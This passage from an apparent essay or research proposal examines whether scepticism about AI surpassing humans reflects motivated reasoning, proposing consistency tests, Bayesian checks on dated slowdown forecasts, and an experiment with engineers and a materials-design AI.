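| Change only how welcome the outcome is | No effect | Less belief in the unwelcome outcome | No effect | Partial: Meikle's Studies 5 and 6 also changed other things |
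| Apply the same growth to a neutral quantity | Underestimates both | Doubts only the AI result | Doubts both, if the reasons apply to both | Partial: Meikle's savings questions had no matching AI version |
| Ask which premise the person gives up, then return to it later | Gives up none once the sums are clear | Drops the revision when it no longer helps | Keeps the revision | None on AI |
| Ask for a dated slowdown and check afterwards | Needs no slowdown once the sums are clear | Finds an excuse and keeps the same confidence | Loses confidence if no slowdown comes | A few dated forecasts, but no systematic test |
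| Pay for accuracy | Improves only if people can find the right method | Gap between welcome and unwelcome versions shrinks | No effect | Politics and compound growth, not AI |
| Reduce the threat | No effect | Belief rises | No effect | Climate change, not AI |
| Compare trust in welcome and unwelcome messages | No gap | Trusts welcome messages more | No gap | Politics, not AI |

Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* helps explain why it matters which premise a person gives up. In his model, people have a few core beliefs they want to hold and many others they would be happy to get right. They distort the others to protect a core belief without becoming incoherent. For example, a voter who reads that her favourite politician is corrupt may decide that the newspaper is biased, though she has no particular feelings about newspapers.

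Someone who wants humans to stay ahead might say that AI's growth is bound to slow, but assume constant growth when asked how soon AI will find a cure for dementia. A person who sincerely expects a slowdown should also expect a later cure.

Little's model also predicts that wishes distort uncertain beliefs most. When uncertainty follows a bell curve, a wish shifts a person's estimate by the strength of the wish times the variance. Suppose someone expects AI to pass an exam in 2028, with a standard deviation of one year, and a wish shifts that date by three months. If their standard deviation for the date when AI will surpass humans is ten years, the variance is 100 times as large, and a wish of the same strength shifts that date by 25 years. But reasonable doubt about extrapolation also grows with distance, so greater scepticism about distant forecasts wouldn't be evidence of motivated reasoning.

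Asking a sceptic when she expects AI progress to slow turns a vague doubt into a prediction. Suppose she is 75% sure that AI will level off below human ability. She says there is an 80% chance that a slowdown will be visible by the end of 2028 if she is right, and a 30% chance if she is wrong. If no slowdown appears by then, Bayes' rule says her confidence should fall to about 46%. If she is still 75% sure, she should be able to say what other evidence made up the difference. The sceptic and the researcher would have to agree beforehand on a measure that will still work in 2028, since METR's tasks have already become too easy to show a slowdown clearly.

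The results of paying for accuracy are harder to interpret. Little notes that when researchers pay for correct answers to factual questions, Democrats and Republicans answer more similarly but not much more accurately. Payment may mainly stop people from using their answers to support a party. Thaler's participants favoured their own side even with money at stake, so payment doesn't reliably remove motivated reasoning. Researchers also can't sensibly pay people today for being right about 2060.

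Some evidence suggests that making a conclusion less threatening can make people more willing to accept it. Druckman and McGrath describe a study in which supporters of free markets, who are often sceptical about climate change, found the evidence for it more credible after reading about geoengineering, a solution that didn't threaten their values. But they add that researchers disagree about which messages work and for whom, and other attempts to appeal to people's values have failed.

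Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* describes a way to change people's motives without giving them any information about the subject. In an experiment with over 2,000 Americans, he told some that they had done well or badly on an earlier survey, and others that their answers were like or unlike everyone else's. They then played a game in which they learned political facts from unreliable signals. The conference abstract doesn't report the results. The same method would suit beliefs about AI, because hearing that they did well on a survey gives people no evidence about how fast machines are improving. If it made them more willing to believe that machines will surpass humans, self-esteem would be the likely reason.

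### A better version of Meikle's experiment

In Study 4, people who gave different answers read different conclusions, and comparing computers with chimpanzees instead of humans changed how plausible the conclusion was. A better experiment would give everyone the same premises and the same comparison, and change only the consequences.

Participants could read about an AI that designs new materials. A team of engineers currently produces 1,000 times as many designs that pass a laboratory test, but the AI's output of such designs is growing by 50% a year. If this growth continued for 25 years and the team's output stayed the same, the AI would produce about 25 times as many successful designs as the team. People can picture a 25-fold lead, and its meaning is clear because anyone can count designs.

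Participants should be engineers, since Thaler's results suggest that a threat to strangers may have no effect. All of them would read that a signed contract already settles what happens if the AI overtakes the team, so they would judge only what the AI will be able to do, not whether the consequences would follow. In the welcome version, the engineers keep their salaries and choose their own projects, and in the unwelcome version, they lose their jobs. A neutral group would read nothing about consequences, which would show whether hope raises belief that the AI will overtake the team or dislike lowers it.

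Half of each group would see the AI's output calculated for every year, while the others would get only the starting figures. All participants would then answer these questions:

1. If growth stays at 50%, who will be ahead after 25 years, and by how much?
2. How likely is it that the AI will really overtake the team within 25 years?
3. How likely is it that the AI will be at least 25 times ahead by then?
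4. How much would you like or dislike the AI overtaking the team?

Anyone who understands the calculation but thinks the AI probably won't overtake the team would then say which premise they reject and enter their own figure, and a computer would show them the new result. If they think growth will average 20%, the team will still be about ten times ahead, so their doubt is consistent with their figure. If they say 40%, the AI will be 4.5 times ahead, so they have to accept that it will probably overtake the team or revise something else. They would also need an option to reject the method altogether.

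A week later, participants would answer two seemingly unrelated questions. One would describe a new type of data storage that starts out 1,000 times worse than an old one and improves by 50% a year. The other would ask how fast the same AI's output will grow if it works on materials for artificial joints, which no participant has a reason to fear.

Growth bias would make people underestimate the result in all three versions, and for data storage too, unless they saw the calculation. People with reasonable doubts would still have them after seeing it. They would give much the same probability whether the consequences were good or bad, and those who expected growth to fall to 20% would still expect something similar when the AI worked on artificial joints. They might also doubt the storage forecast, though they could have good reasons to think storage will improve for longer.

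If motivated reasoning explained the resistance, people would understand the calculation but give a lower probability when the engineers stood to lose their jobs, and those who disliked the outcome most should lower it the most. They would also reject more premises in the unwelcome version, then drop those objections when the AI worked on artificial joints. People who accepted that the AI would overtake the team, but not that it would be 25 times ahead, would be doubting the exact figure, which is reasonable whatever outcome they want.

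A gap could still appear without motivated reasoning, because engineers who expect to lose their jobs may strike, sabotage the AI or persuade politicians to ban it. A sensible forecaster would account for that, so the questions should ask what the AI could do if nobody tried to stop it.

The experiment would need roughly 2,500 people, including the neutral group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap between the welcome and unwelcome versions as small as the overall gap in Study 4.

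### What the tests would miss

Most people probably have more than one reason for doubt. Suppose that engineers who see the calculation give the AI a 55% chance in the welcome version and 45% in the unwelcome one, while those who don't see it give 35% and 25%. Seeing the calculation raises the estimate by 20 points, and a welcome outcome raises it by 10. Even engineers who see the calculation and welcome the outcome still have 45% doubt, which may be reasonable. These averages don't show which cause affected any particular engineer.

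The causes can also reinforce one another. Someone who likes a low estimate has less reason to check it, so they may not catch a calculation error. In that case, showing people the calculation should change their estimates more in the unwelcome version.

A motive is harder to detect when it leads someone to a good reason. An engineer who fears for his job might read about S-curves, become convinced that growth always slows, and apply this to every technology, including the ones he likes. He would pass the consistency tests even though he would never have read about S-curves without the fear. Random assignment might show that threatened people find more objections on average, but his answers would look just like those of someone who studied S-curves out of curiosity.

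People can also fail a consistency test for reasons other than motivated reasoning. They may forget what they said a week earlier, change their minds after more thought, or see a difference between two cases that the researcher missed. Researchers can be biased by what they want to find, too, and Druckman and McGrath admit that they may have looked for ambiguous evidence because it suited their argument.

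A motivated belief can be true. If AI levels off below human ability, people who predicted that out of wounded pride will have been right. Honest reasoning can also lead to false beliefs. Druckman and McGrath cite research showing that people believe in climate change more on unusually warm days, whatever they believed before. They are responding to evidence rather than protecting an opinion, but one warm day is almost no evidence about the climate.

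### Testing people who expect AI to surpass humans

People who accept the conclusion should take the same tests. In the materials experiment, the unwelcome version could tell investors in AI companies that the AI will belong to a competitor if it overtakes the engineers. If these investors gave the AI a lower chance of overtaking the engineers than investors who expected to own it did, they would be making the mistake that critics attribute to sceptics. In Thaler's design, enthusiasts who hope for an early date should trust the message "earlier" no more than the message "later".

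An enthusiast should also say in advance what would count against their view. Suppose an enthusiast is 80% sure that AI won't level off below human ability, and agrees with the sceptic about how likely a slowdown by the end of 2028 is if AI will level off there and how likely it is if AI won't. If the slowdown comes, the enthusiast's confidence should fall to 60%. An enthusiast who instead calls this slowdown and the next one brief pauses is protecting a belief, just like a sceptic who keeps postponing the date of the predicted slowdown.

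Enthusiasts can test themselves by extending a trend they don't like. The cost of training the largest models has also been growing exponentially, and another ten years of that growth would take a $100 million training run close to $1 trillion. Most enthusiasts would say spending will level off long before then. They may have a good reason to think AI's abilities will keep improving anyway, such as cheaper chips or better algorithms. But they have to give that reason, because they are relying on one exponential trend after refusing to extend another.
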